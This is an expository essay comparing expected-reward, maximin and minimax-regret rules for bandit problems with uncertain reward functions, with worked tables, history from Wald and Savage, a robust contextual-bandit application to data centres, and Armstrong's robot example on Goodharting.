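# Average-case and worst-case choice in bandit problems with uncertain rewards

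## Bandit problems, uncertain rewards and three rules for choosing

In a bandit problem, someone must choose among several options without knowing what each is worth. The options are called arms, and choosing one is called pulling it. The terms come from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay differently. He traces the subject to a 1933 paper by Thompson and says its original application was the design of clinical trials that yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, list ad placement, website optimisation and packet routing among its modern uses.

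Most of this work assumes that the chooser sees a reward after each pull and that this reward is what matters. The choice is harder when several hypotheses about the arms' values could be true. The chooser can then pick the arm that does best on average across the hypotheses, usually called the average-case aim, or the arm with the best guarantee under the least favorable hypothesis, usually called the worst-case aim. These can be different arms, and "worst-case" itself covers at least two rules that can lead to different choices.

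### One pull and many

The standard model has $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. In each round the chooser pulls one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The chooser sees only that reward. In one of Slivkins's examples, a news site shows each visitor a headline and records whether the visitor clicks. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and nobody finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

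In the long run, an arm's value is its mean reward, which for a headline is the probability of a click. A *reward function* $R$ assigns each arm $a$ its value $R(a)$, which is the mean reward when payouts vary by chance.

With many rounds ahead, each pull earns a reward and also gives information about the arm that can guide later choices. The chooser therefore has to balance exploring arms with short records against exploiting the arm with the best record so far. Robbins studied the two-armed case in 1952. *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2011) recounts that he showed that a player who explores each arm in an ever smaller share of the rounds can, in the very long run, reach the same average reward as one who knew the means all along.

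When a bandit problem allows only one pull, the chooser cannot use what the payout reveals, so the only question is how to weigh what the chooser already believes. The rules for handling uncertainty are easiest to see in one-pull problems because learning does not affect the choice.

### Three things the chooser may not know

"Uncertain reward" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

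A machine that flips a fair coin and pays 20 on heads and nothing on tails has a mean payout of 10. A chooser who knows this still does not know what the next pull will pay, however many pulls they have made. This is chance in a single payout, and the rules defined below all average over it.

Now suppose that the coin may be biased, so its mean is unknown and must be estimated from pulls. For payouts between 0 and 1, Slivkins bounds the error with a "confidence radius" of $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$. After $n$ pulls, with $n$ set in advance, the observed average lies within this radius of the true mean with probability at least $1-2/T^4$. Halving the radius takes four times as many pulls.

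In the remaining case, the chooser never observes the reward function. Slivkins's medical example assumes, for simplicity, that the doctor observes each treatment's effectiveness as a number between 0 and 1, but someone has to supply that number. If one drug lowers blood pressure more than another but leaves patients tired, a trial with a million patients will measure both effects precisely without settling how much tiredness a given drop in pressure is worth. Manski (2019) describes a related problem in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. He calls the truth *partially identified* when the assumptions and the kind of data available rule out some possibilities but leave more than one, even with unlimited data.

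Pulling an arm more often is a sensible way to learn its unknown mean, but it gives no information about an unobserved reward function that the payouts do not depend on. The two problems are easy to confuse because in both the chooser "does not know what the arms are worth".

### Priors, posteriors and uncertainty sets

Suppose that two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, are possible. A *prior* gives each of them a probability before any data arrive. A *posterior* gives their probabilities afterwards, by Bayes's rule:

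$$p(R \mid x) = \frac{p(R)\,P(x \mid R)}{\sum_{R'} p(R')\,P(x \mid R')}$$

Here $P(x \mid R)$ is the probability of seeing the data $x$ if $R$ is the true function. Suppose the prior puts 80% on $R_1$, and the chooser then sees a hint that has probability 0.3 under $R_1$ and 0.9 under $R_2$. The posterior on $R_1$ is $0.24/(0.24+0.18)$, or about 57%.

Some choosers cannot honestly assign a probability to each possibility. Manski observes that Bayesians have long struggled to say where priors should come from, and that the standard "objective" priors do not solve the problem, because there is no agreement on which to use and the choice affects the decision. A chooser without a prior can still list the possibilities. This list is the *uncertainty set*, written $U$ here. Its members can also be probability distributions, for someone with several priors in mind. Evidence can change a prior without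 changing the uncertainty set. The hint above lowered the probability of $R_1$ from 80% to 57%, but it left the uncertainty set unchanged because either function could have produced it.

### Regret, averaged and at its worst

Regret is what the best arm would have given, less what the chooser got. For one pull of arm $a$ when $R$ is true:

$$\text{regret}(a,R) = \max_b R(b) - R(a)$$

Unlike plain reward, regret accounts for how much reward a problem offers. Earning 3 is a perfect result if the best arm gives 3, while earning 50 is a poor one if the best arm gives 100. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) likewise describes regret as a way to make results from different problems comparable.

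Slivkins writes total regret, the sum of the shortfalls over $T$ rounds, as $R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$, where $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean of the arm pulled in round $t$. (This $R(T)$ is unrelated to the reward function $R$.) If the best headline draws a click from 6% of visitors and another draws 5%, then showing the weaker one to 3,000 people adds 30 clicks of regret. The sum uses means rather than payouts, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce it. Regret is still random, because the chooser's pulls depend on the outcomes of earlier ones, and most results in the field concern its expected value.

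Regret depends on which reward function is true, which is exactly what the chooser does not know. To compare ways of choosing, one has to boil the possibilities down to a single number. *Bayesian regret* averages over the prior, as *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) defines it. *Worst-case regret* takes the largest expected regret over everything in the uncertainty set:

$$\text{Bayesian: } \sum_{R} p(R)\,\text{regret}(a,R) \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case: } \max_{R \in U}\, \text{regret}(a,R)$$

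### The three rules

The first principle is to drop any arm if another does at least as well under every possible reward function and better under at least one. Manski calls this principle "close to universally accepted". Choosing among the remaining arms is harder, and he sets out three rules for doing so.

The *expected-reward rule* is the average-case rule. Choose the arm whose reward, averaged over the prior (or over the posterior, once there are data), is highest:

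$$\max_a \sum_{R} p(R)\,R(a)$$

The *maximin rule* needs no probabilities for the reward functions. Find each arm's lowest reward over the uncertainty set, and choose the arm for which that lowest figure is highest:

$$\max_a \min_{R \in U} R(a)$$

The *minimax-regret rule* does without those probabilities too, but it looks at shortfalls. Find each arm's largest regret over the uncertainty set, and choose the arm for which it is smallest:

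$$\min_a \max_{R \in U} \big[\max_b R(b) - R(a)\big]$$

Minimising Bayesian regret is equivalent to maximising expected reward, so it does not give a fourth rule. Bayesian regret is the average reward of the best arm minus the average reward of the chosen arm, and the choice does not affect the first term. The distinction between reward and regret matters only when the chooser considers the worst case.

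Maximin and minimax regret sometimes choose the same arm. If the best arm is worth the same amount $M$ under every reward function, regret is just $M - R(a)$, so the arm with the highest minimum reward also has the smallest maximum regret. Manski notes this special case and says that people sometimes confuse the two rules. They differ in general because maximin ranks arms by their lowest possible reward, while minimax regret ranks them by how far they can fall short of the best achievable reward.

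The smallest useful example has two arms. The risky arm gives a reward of 10 under $R_1$ and 0 under $R_2$, while the sure arm gives 5 under both. The prior probability of $R_1$ is 80%.

| Arm | Under $R_1$ | Under $R_2$ | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Sure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The expected-reward rule picks the risky arm, 8 against 5. Maximin picks the sure arm, because a floor of 5 beats a floor of 0. Minimax regret gives a tie. If $R_1$ is true, the sure arm earns 5 where 10 was available; if $R_2$ is true, the risky arm earns nothing where 5 was available. Either way the largest regret is 5. (The Bayesian regrets are 1 for the risky arm and 4 for the sure one, and the difference of 3 is the same as the difference between 8 and 5.)

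The three rules respond differently when the numbers change. The expected-reward rule switches to the sure arm once the probability of $R_1$ drops below one half. After the single hint described earlier, the risky arm still averages about 5.7, so the rule picks it. After a second, independent hint of the same kind, the average falls to about 3.1 and the rule picks the sure arm. Maximin does not use the probabilities, so it would pick the sure arm even if $R_2$ had one chance in a million. It would also do so if the risky arm paid 10,000 under $R_1$. Minimax regret does not use the probabilities either, but it does depend on the size of that payoff. It picks the risky arm if the 10 is raised to 11 and the sure arm if it is lowered to 9.

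The three rules can each choose a different arm only if there are at least three arms, and this example has two. If the expected-reward rule and maximin choose different arms here, minimax regret must either choose the same arm as one of them or rank the two arms equally.

### Wald and Savage

Maximin as a rule for statistical decisions comes from Abraham Wald, who reached the United States in 1938 as a refugee from Austria and recast statistics as a theory of what to do under uncertainty. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, finds the idea already in a paper of 1939, and from 1945 Wald presented it as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature. He granted that Nature can hardly be said to want to hurt anyone. He thought it not unreasonable to act as if it did, given that its choice is unknown. (A biography of Wald from the University of St Andrews records a disagreement over how much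 he owed here to von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.)

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, works with losses, so his rule is to minimise the maximum expected loss, which is maximin with the sign reversed. He recommends it when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. He also shows that, under weak conditions, the worst-case solution is the best average-case choice for a *least favourable* prior, meaning one that makes the best attainable average reward as low as possible. In the two-arm example, any prior that gives $R_1$ at most half the probability is least favourable. The best attainable average under such a prior is 5, which the sure arm provides.

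Leonard Savage, who had worked with Wald in a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, contributed to both of the other rules. Reviewing Wald's book in 1951, he defined loss as regret, which is the most that any act could earn in a given state minus what the chosen act earns there. Giocoli says Savage presented the result as Wald's own principle, whereas *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) credits Savage with a different formalisation. The two accounts can be reconciled because, in Wald's set-up, the correct decision has zero loss in every state. The best attainable loss is therefore the same in every state, which is the special case in which the two worst-case rules agree.

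Manski quotes Savage calling maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complaining that it can lead people to act as though they were completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they gather. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Savage proposed minimax regret as the remedy, and that Parmigiani later argued that minimax regret has the same flaw.

In 1954, Savage gave the average-case rule its best-known defence in *The Foundations of Statistics*. His theory of subjective expected utility shows that someone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising an average weighted by personal probabilities. On this view, an individual always has a prior. Giocoli reports that in the 1951 review Savage still saw a use for the worst-case rule in groups, where members may assign different probabilities and there is no reason to favour any one member's. *Systemic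 Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes the choice between the rules as still controversial, and maximin as ultra-conservative by design.

### Worst case over what, and of what

Writers who use the term "worst case" can avoid much confusion by stating what varies and what they are measuring. Suppose the choice is between the earlier machine, which pays 20 or nothing on a fair coin flip, and an arm that always pays 6. If the worst case is taken over coin flips, the machine's lowest payout is 0, so the steady arm wins. If it is taken over reward functions, and the coin is fair under all of them, the machine's lowest mean payout is 10, so the machine wins. Bandit theory has a third version, which Slivkins calls adversarial rewards, where the payouts can be arbitrary in every round, as if an opponent had picked them to fool the chooser. In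 all three versions, the quantity measured can be reward or regret.

Which reward functions are in the uncertainty set matters just as much. Suppose the two-arm example also includes a third reward function, under which the sure arm gives a reward of −1 and the risky arm gives 0. The sure arm's worst-case reward is now −1 and the risky arm's is still 0, so maximin switches to the risky arm, however far-fetched the third function is.

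## Three arms and two possible reward functions

A third arm is enough to make the three rules disagree completely. Keep the two possible reward functions and the 80% prior on $R_1$, and let the arms now be these:

| Arm | Under $R_1$ | Under $R_2$ | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

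The expected-reward rule picks A, minimax regret picks B and maximin picks C. The best available reward is A's 10 under $R_1$ and C's 5 under $R_2$. B falls only 3 short under $R_1$ and 1 short under $R_2$, while A falls 5 short under $R_2$ and C falls 5 short under $R_1$. No arm does at least as well as another under both functions, so dropping dominated arms removes nothing.

### The beliefs at which the average-case choice changes

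Write $p$ for the probability of $R_1$. A then averages $10p$, B averages $7p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 3p$, and C gives 5 whatever $p$ is. B beats C when $4 + 3p > 5$, which means $p > 1/3$. A beats B when $10p > 4 + 3p$, which means $p > 4/7$. So the expected-reward rule picks C below one third, B between one third and four sevenths, and A above that. (A and C tie at one half, but B averages 5.5 there and beats both.)

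The chooser therefore doesn't need an exact prior. A chooser who puts 60% on $R_1$ picks the same arm as one who puts 95% on it, and evidence changes the choice only if it moves the belief across a threshold. The hint from the previous section, which was three times as likely under $R_2$ as under $R_1$, lowers an 80% belief in $R_1$ to exactly 4/7, where A and B tie. A second independent hint lowers it to 4/13, about 31%, and the rule picks C. Neither hint affects the two worst-case rules.

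### Moving the zero point under one function

Adding 10 to every arm's reward under $R_2$ and leaving $R_1$ unchanged gives A (10, 10), B (7, 14) and C (5, 15). Each function still ranks the arms in the same order, with the same gaps between them. But the arms' lowest rewards are now 10, 7 and 5, so maximin now chooses A instead of C.

With a smaller bonus, between 1 and 7, maximin picks B, so changing a single constant can make it pick any of the three arms. In the original table, A and B both have their lowest rewards under $R_2$, and maximin picks the arm it would pick if $R_2$ were the only function. After the bonus of 10, every arm has its lowest reward under $R_1$ (A's is the same under both), and maximin picks the arm it would pick if $R_1$ were the only function.

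The bonus doesn't change which arm the other two rules choose. At the 80% prior, it raises every arm's average by 2, so their order stays the same. It also raises every arm's reward under $R_2$ by the same amount, including the best arm's, so no regret changes.

Whether this counts against maximin depends on what the numbers represent. If they are sums of money, a person who fears ending up poor has a reason to respond to the bonus. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two hypotheses about what is worth having, there may be no fact about where zero lies on each scale. The choice between A and C would then depend on an arbitrary convention. The same problem arises for rewards inferred from human judgements.

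Moving the zero of one reward function does not affect the choices of the average-reward and minimax-regret rules, but changing its unit can. Multiplying every reward under $R_2$ by 10 makes A, B and C worth 0, 40 and 50 there, without changing how either function ranks the arms. But C now averages 14, against 13.6 for B and 8 for A, and the largest regrets are 50 for A, 10 for B and 5 for C, so both rules switch to C. All three rules require the two functions to share a unit, and maximin also requires them to share a zero.

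### Adding an arm that nobody takes

If we add a fourth arm, D, to the original table, worth 0 under $R_1$ and 10 under $R_2$, the best available reward under $R_2$ rises from 5 to 10, so the regrets of A, B and C under $R_2$ each rise by 5.

| Arm | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | – | 10 |

Adding D changes the minimax-regret choice from B to C, even though D is not chosen and does not affect the rewards of B or C. The expected-reward choice is still A, since D's average reward is only 2, and the maximin choice is still C.

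The statistician Herman Chernoff thought this a serious fault in minimax regret. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of his 1954 book, illustrates it with a customer who changes an order from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. The customer violates the principle that an arm rejected from a short menu should not be chosen from a longer one that includes everything on the short menu. This principle is usually called Chernoff's condition or Sen's α (University of Washington, *Decisions Under Ignorance*). It assumes that the new arm's availability gives no information about which reward function is correct. If adding D made $R_2$ more likely, it would be sensible to revise the prior, and changing the choice would not be a mistake.

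Computing regret for two arms at a time keeps a third from affecting the comparison, but this repair fails because the comparisons can form a cycle. For example, arms X, Y and Z could have rewards (6, 3, 0), (0, 6, 3) and (3, 0, 6) under three possible reward functions. Between X and Y, X has a maximum regret of 3 and Y has a maximum regret of 6, so X wins. By the same arithmetic, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so every arm loses to one of the others.

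Savage accepted the objection but kept the rule. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody claimed the rule selects the best act; they claimed only that it is a rule of thumb for cases where "best" is hard to apply. He also pointed out that menu dependence looks less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. The members want different things, and a new option gives some of them a new reason to object to the old plan.

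### Letting a chance device choose

Suppose that instead of naming one arm, the chooser picks at random, taking A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7. If $R_1$ is true, the expected regret is $\tfrac{2}{7}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{5}{7}\cdot 3 = \tfrac{15}{7}$. If $R_2$ is true, it is $\tfrac{2}{7}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{5}{7}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{15}{7}$. The largest expected regret is therefore about 2.14, compared with 3 for the best single arm.

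Mixing A and B helps because A has its larger regret under $R_2$ and B has its larger regret under $R_1$. Giving A more weight lowers expected regret under $R_1$ and raises it under $R_2$, so the best mix makes the two equal. If A gets weight $q$, they are equal when $3(1-q) = 5q + (1-q)$, which gives $q = 2/7$.

To see that no other mix does better, suppose the chooser assigns prior probability $p$ to $R_1$. The Bayesian regrets are then $5(1-p)$ for A, $1+2p$ for B and $5p$ for C. At $p = 4/7$, they are 15/7, 15/7 and 20/7, so no arm, and therefore no mix of arms, has an average regret below 15/7. A mix's average regret can't exceed the larger of its expected regrets under $R_1$ and $R_2$, so every mix has an expected regret of at least 15/7 under one of them. The mix of A and B has a worst-case expected regret of exactly 15/7, so it is optimal.

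This prior is the least favourable one for regret. Each arm's Bayesian regret is a straight line when plotted against $p$, and the lowest line at each $p$ gives the regret of the best average-case choice. This regret rises along C's line up to $p = 1/3$, then less steeply along B's line to a peak of 15/7 at $p = 4/7$, where B's line meets A's, and then falls along A's line. The peak is at one of the two beliefs where the expected-reward choice changes. C is not in the mix because its regret at the peak is higher than that of A and B.

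### The minimax theorem and its conditions

The two calculations gave the same number, and von Neumann's minimax theorem says that they always will. In symbols, with $q$ for the probabilities of the chance device and $p$ for the prior:

$$\min_q \max_{R \in U} \sum_a q(a)\,\text{regret}(a,R) \;=\; \max_p \min_a \sum_{R \in U} p(R)\,\text{regret}(a,R)$$

The left side is the best guarantee that a randomising chooser can get. The right side is the Bayesian regret of the best average-case choice under the least favourable prior. The left side can never be smaller than the right, by the argument about averages just given. The theorem shows that the two sides are equal.

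This explains Wald's result that a worst-case optimum is also an average-case optimum for the least favourable prior. The mix of A and B has an expected regret of at most 15/7 under either function, so its average regret under the 4/7 prior is also at most 15/7, and no other choice has a lower average under that prior. The converse fails because A alone, B alone and every mix of the two are equally good on average under the 4/7 prior, yet A alone can have a regret of 5. The prior narrows the choice to A and B, but the equal-regret condition is needed to determine their weights.

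The theorem covers maximin too, with reward in place of regret. The best average reward is lowest, at 5, for every $p$ up to 1/3, and C attains it. Randomising therefore can't raise maximin's guarantee above 5 in this table. A maximin chooser acts like someone who thinks $R_1$ has at most one chance in three, and a chooser who minimises the largest expected regret acts like someone who puts it at exactly four in seven. Neither comes near the stated 80%. (Least favourable priors have a further use with repeated pulls, where they help to prove limits on what any method can achieve.)

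In the simple version Savage gives, the result assumes that the lists of arms and reward functions are finite. Infinite lists can often be handled too, but they need further assumptions. The chooser must also be willing to judge a mix by its expected regret. But someone who draws A from the device then faces a possible regret of 5, and may well want to draw again.

The equation depends on randomisation. Without it, the best guarantee in the table is 3, while the right side of the equation is still 15/7. The single arm with the smallest worst-case regret may not maximise average reward under any prior. For example, if three arms are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the third has the smallest worst-case regret, 6 against 10 for the others. But under every prior, one of the other two averages at least 5, so an average-case chooser would never pick the third.

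The device must also be independent of which reward function is true. If an opponent could see the draw before picking the function, A would always have a regret of 5 and B would always have a regret of 3. The mix would then have an expected regret of $\tfrac{2}{7}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{5}{7}\cdot 3 = 25/7$, about 3.6, which is worse than the regret of 3 from choosing B outright.

Chernoff's objection still holds when the chooser can randomise, but the example has to change. With D (0, 10) on the menu, the best mix gives B probability 10/13 and D probability 3/13, so the chooser now uses D. If D's reward under $R_1$ is −10 instead of 0, the best choice is C with certainty. Adding this version of D moves the chooser from a mix of A and B to C, even though the chooser never picks D. Savage describes this possibility.

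As Savage observes, a weighted average can't be larger than all of its terms, so someone who trusts a prior can't do better on average by mixing arms than by choosing the best one. At the 80% prior, the mix averages about 6.86, which is less than A's 8 but more than B's 6.4. The mix also has lower worst-case regret than B, so someone who would otherwise choose B has two reasons to prefer the mix.

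### Axioms that no rule can satisfy together

Each of the oddities above violates a general principle that sounds reasonable on its own. Around 1951, several people tried to choose between the rules by listing such principles and checking which rule satisfies them. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) is an axiomatic study of this kind, written for RAND, the American research organisation. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz took his axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff.

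Three of the principles matter most here. Adding the same bonus to every arm under one reward function should not change the choice. Adding an arm should not change how the old arms compare, a condition Milnor called row adjunction. Listing the same reward function twice should not matter, because how finely someone divides the possibilities is partly arbitrary.

A chooser without a prior might give every function equal weight. This rule satisfies the first two principles but violates the last. With equal weights on $R_1$ and $R_2$, B has the highest average reward, 5.5. If the chooser lists $R_1$ twice, the weight on $R_1$ rises to two thirds, and A has the highest average, 6.7 compared with 6 for B.

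| Rule | Ignores a shared bonus | Ignores an added arm | Ignores a duplicated function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | yes | yes | no |
| Maximin | no | yes | yes |
| Minimax regret | yes | no | yes |

No rule that treats the functions symmetrically can have "yes" in all three columns. Suppose a rule did. By symmetry, an arm worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, written $(1,0)$, ties with $(0,1)$. Duplicating the second function makes $(1,0,0)$ tie with $(0,1,1)$. By symmetry $(1,0,0)$ also ties with $(0,1,0)$, so $(0,1,1)$ ties with $(0,1,0)$. Subtracting 1 from both arms under the second function then makes $(0,0,1)$ tie with $(0,0,0)$. An extra 1 under a single function therefore doesn't affect the ranking. Adding 1 under each function in turn shows that $(1,1,1)$ ties with $(0,0,0)$, so the rule ranks an arm certain to be worth 1 level with an arm certain to be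 worth nothing.

The expected-reward rule with a personal prior avoids the problem by dropping symmetry. It doesn't have to treat $R_1$ and $R_2$ alike, and if someone lists $R_2$ twice, the two copies share its 20% probability. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) listed eight desirable properties and noted that none of the common criteria has them all. His iterated version of minimax regret, which uses no prior, has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions. He gave examples to show that the conditions can't be removed.

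### The case for each rule

Savage rested the average-case rule largely on his *sure-thing principle*. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes the next presidential election will affect its value. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, their ranking can't depend on what those shared consequences are.

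Suppose we add a third reward function to the table, under which all three arms are worth −1. This function gives no reason to prefer one arm over another, so a chooser who preferred C should still prefer C. Maximin violates this requirement because every arm's lowest reward is now −1, so it ranks all three equally.

Savage gives a more everyday example, in which someone is deciding whether to use a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a payoff of −10, because of injuries, if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. The maximin choice is to throw it away. This remains true however many tests suggest that the ladder is sound, as long as the tests could be wrong, because a defective ladder might pass them and using it would then have a payoff of −10 instead of −1.

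Still, a person sometimes needs a guaranteed minimum. If any reward below 5 means bankruptcy, C is the only arm in the table that rules bankruptcy out, and how much better A might have done doesn't matter. Ideally the numbers would already reflect how bad bankruptcy is, but putting a figure on that may be harder than naming the level to stay above. Maximin also ranks any two arms the same way regardless of which other arms are available, whereas minimax regret's ranking can change.

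The best defence of minimax regret, though a modest one, also comes from Savage. He imagines a friend who has a broker's tip and urges him to choose a different act. Savage can reply that he respects the friend's sources, but that anyone can see the most he stands to lose by his own choice, and the friend's act offers no such assurance. He would say the same to someone who pointed out that he himself believes in personal probabilities, because his own are too vague to give him a definite bound like this one. The argument works when the guaranteed maximum regret is small and the other act risks a regret many times larger.

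By that standard, the three-arm table is a weak case for minimax regret. The best mix guarantees a regret of at most 15/7, and A's largest regret is 5, only a little over twice as much. The case looks much stronger if A's reward under $R_2$ is −100 instead of 0. With 99% on $R_1$, A still has the best average, 8.9 against about 7 for B, but its largest regret is now 105, while B's is still 3. If the chooser's 99% should have been 90%, A's average is −1. Choosing B removes the need to judge whether one's own confidence should be 90% or 99%, which few people can do.

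Savage's rule also has a political defence. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it to elected decision-makers who may have to justify a decision afterwards, and notes that policy analysts at RAND use it a lot. Investigators at a later inquiry know which reward function was true, and they compare what happened with the best result that was available. An official who expects an inquiry has a personal reason to keep regret small, though it isn't obvious that the public shares that reason.

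However, minimax regret can give weight to possibilities that nobody takes seriously. In 1954, Savage considered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone following the rule would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, although Savage thought any reader would gladly have bet against obsolescence. The worst-case guarantee can also bring only a small improvement in the worst case and much poorer results elsewhere. In an example he credits to Herman Rubin, someone estimates an unknown proportion from 100,000 observations, and the loss is the square of the error. The minimax estimate pulls the observed proportion slightly towards one half. If the true proportion is exactly one half, this improves on the ordinary estimate by 0.64%. If it is more than about 0.04 away from one half, the ordinary estimate does better, and its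 advantage grows with the distance.

### A bandit with misreported context

The split between worst-case reward and worst-case regret also appears in a bandit problem with many rounds. In a *contextual* bandit, the chooser sees some information, called the context, before each pull, and the value of each arm depends on it. *Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context* (Yang and Ren, 2021) considers the case where the reported context is a forecast that may be wrong or that an attacker may have altered. The chooser learns the true context only after the pull, but knows beforehand that it lies within a distance $\Delta$ of the reported one. Each context in that range gives the arms a different set of values, so the range serves as the uncertainty set, with one column of the table for each context.

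The application is choosing among data centres. The arms are the centres, the context is the coming workload $x$, and the cost is the delay users experience, $p_a x + x/(\mu_a - x)$. Here $p_a$ reflects the time data take to reach centre $a$, and $\mu_a$ is the centre's maximum processing rate. The second term grows very fast as the workload approaches capacity.

Here is an invented example of how the rules differ. A nearby centre has no travel delay and a capacity of 9. A distant one has $p_a = 0.8$ and a capacity of 20. The forecast load is 6, and it may be off by 2 either way.

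| Centre | Delay at load 4 | Delay at load 6 | Delay at load 8 | Largest delay | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 0.8 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Distant | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Maximin picks the distant centre because its worst delay is shorter. Minimax regret picks the nearby one, which is much faster at most loads and only slightly slower at the heaviest. Maximin's choice depends only on the delays at load 8, where both centres are slow. Unlike the abstract table, this example has a zero point that is not arbitrary, because a delay of 8 means the same thing at every load. Whether the heaviest load should matter most depends on what the users need.

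Yang and Ren similarly recommend worst-case reward for applications where safety requires avoiding very low rewards, and worst-case regret where the aim is to avoid choices far below the best available. They also note that maximin minimises only a "pseudo" regret, because it compares two arms under different contexts, each the worst for its arm.

In their setting the chooser must also learn how reward depends on context and arm. Both algorithms start from an *upper confidence bound*, the estimated reward plus an allowance for its uncertainty. MaxMinUCB finds each arm's lowest bound over the range of contexts and picks the arm for which it is highest. For each arm, MinWD finds the largest gap between that arm's bound and the best arm's bound at the same context, then picks the arm with the smallest such gap.

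Yang and Ren prove that MaxMinUCB's total reward is at least what a maximin chooser who knew the reward function could guarantee, minus a loss from learning that becomes negligible per round. They prove the matching result about regret for MinWD, provided that similar pairs of context and arm keep recurring. The regret caused by forecast errors remains. The chooser learns from past pulls how the centres perform at each load, but this doesn't correct the next forecast, so the bound on regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

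A simulation of the data-centre problem then compared both algorithms with a version that assumed the forecast was correct. MaxMinUCB did best on pseudo regret and MinWD did best on worst-case regret, as the theory predicts. On the regret they actually incurred, MinWD did well and MaxMinUCB was not the best of the three. The simulated forecast errors were random and spread evenly over the permitted range, so this last comparison is weak evidence of how either algorithm would perform against an attacker.

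## A robot that never observes its reward

The three rules also apply to a chooser who acts forever, as long as nothing the chooser sees depends on which reward function is true. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes such a robot. It moves on a track of three squares, and each turn it can move one square or stay put. One reward function gives 1 for each turn on the left square and nothing elsewhere. The other gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left function and 49.9% to the right, and it never receives evidence that could change these probabilities.

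The robot never observes its reward, so it has nothing to learn and can choose its whole plan at the start. The problem is therefore equivalent to a single pull in which each plan is an arm, even though it has many turns. Once the robot has arrived, staying on the left is worth 0.501 per turn on average and staying on the right is worth 0.499. The expected-reward rule therefore keeps the robot on the left forever, and a reward function with almost half the probability has no effect on what it does.

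To many people this looks like a case of Goodhart's law. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the usual wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In his example, a university department counts publications to gauge its research success. At first, raising the count also improves the research. Later the staff run short of time and publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

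Armstrong argues that the robot is not mistaken to pursue the slightly likelier function without limit. In his view, this seems like a similar mistake only because we know things about our own preferences that the example leaves out.

### Agreement before anyone knows the probabilities

Suppose one person cares only about reward on the left and another cares only about reward on the right. Neither knows yet which reward function the robot will find more probable, and the chances are equal. Should the robot pursue whichever function it finds more probable?

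Each person then has an even chance of full reward or nothing, which is 0.5 per turn in expectation. If the robot instead kept walking back and forth, the obvious fair alternative, it would spend two turns in every four on the middle square and each person would get only 0.25 per turn, so both should prefer the first plan. Once the probabilities are known, the person on the right gets nothing and would rather have had almost any other plan. In Armstrong's terms, the two reward functions agree *ex ante* (before the probabilities are known), and the losing one disagrees only *ex post*.

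The argument against sharing is weaker than it looks, because it rests entirely on the turns lost to travel. If the robot stays 100 turns at each end before crossing, each person gets 100 turns of reward in every 202, or about 0.495 per turn. Longer stays bring this as close to 0.5 as anyone likes, though never to 0.5 itself, and sharing removes the risk of getting nothing. Someone who disliked that risk could reasonably insist on sharing even before the probabilities were known.

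Armstrong points out that pursuing the *less* probable function, or picking one at random, is just as good ex ante. So the agreement doesn't depend on the probabilities being informative. A designer who trusts the probabilities has a separate reason to follow the more probable function, since it is more likely to be the true one. At 50.1% this reason is negligible. If the robot's beliefs were 90% and 10%, the ex ante agreement would be the same, but following the likelier function would earn 0.9 per turn on average, compared with 0.5 for a random pick and 0.1 for the less likely function.

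### The cost of a guarantee

Armstrong does not apply the worst-case rules to his robot, so the following figures are not his. If we ignore travel time, staying left earns 0 if the right function is true, and staying right earns 0 if the left function is true. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose a side and stays there, it earns an expected 0.5 per turn under either function. No plan can guarantee more, because the robot occupies one square at a time. Its rewards under the two functions therefore add up to at most 1 per turn, and the smaller is at most 0.5.

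The coin satisfies minimax regret as well as maximin, because the best plan earns 1 per turn whichever function is true.

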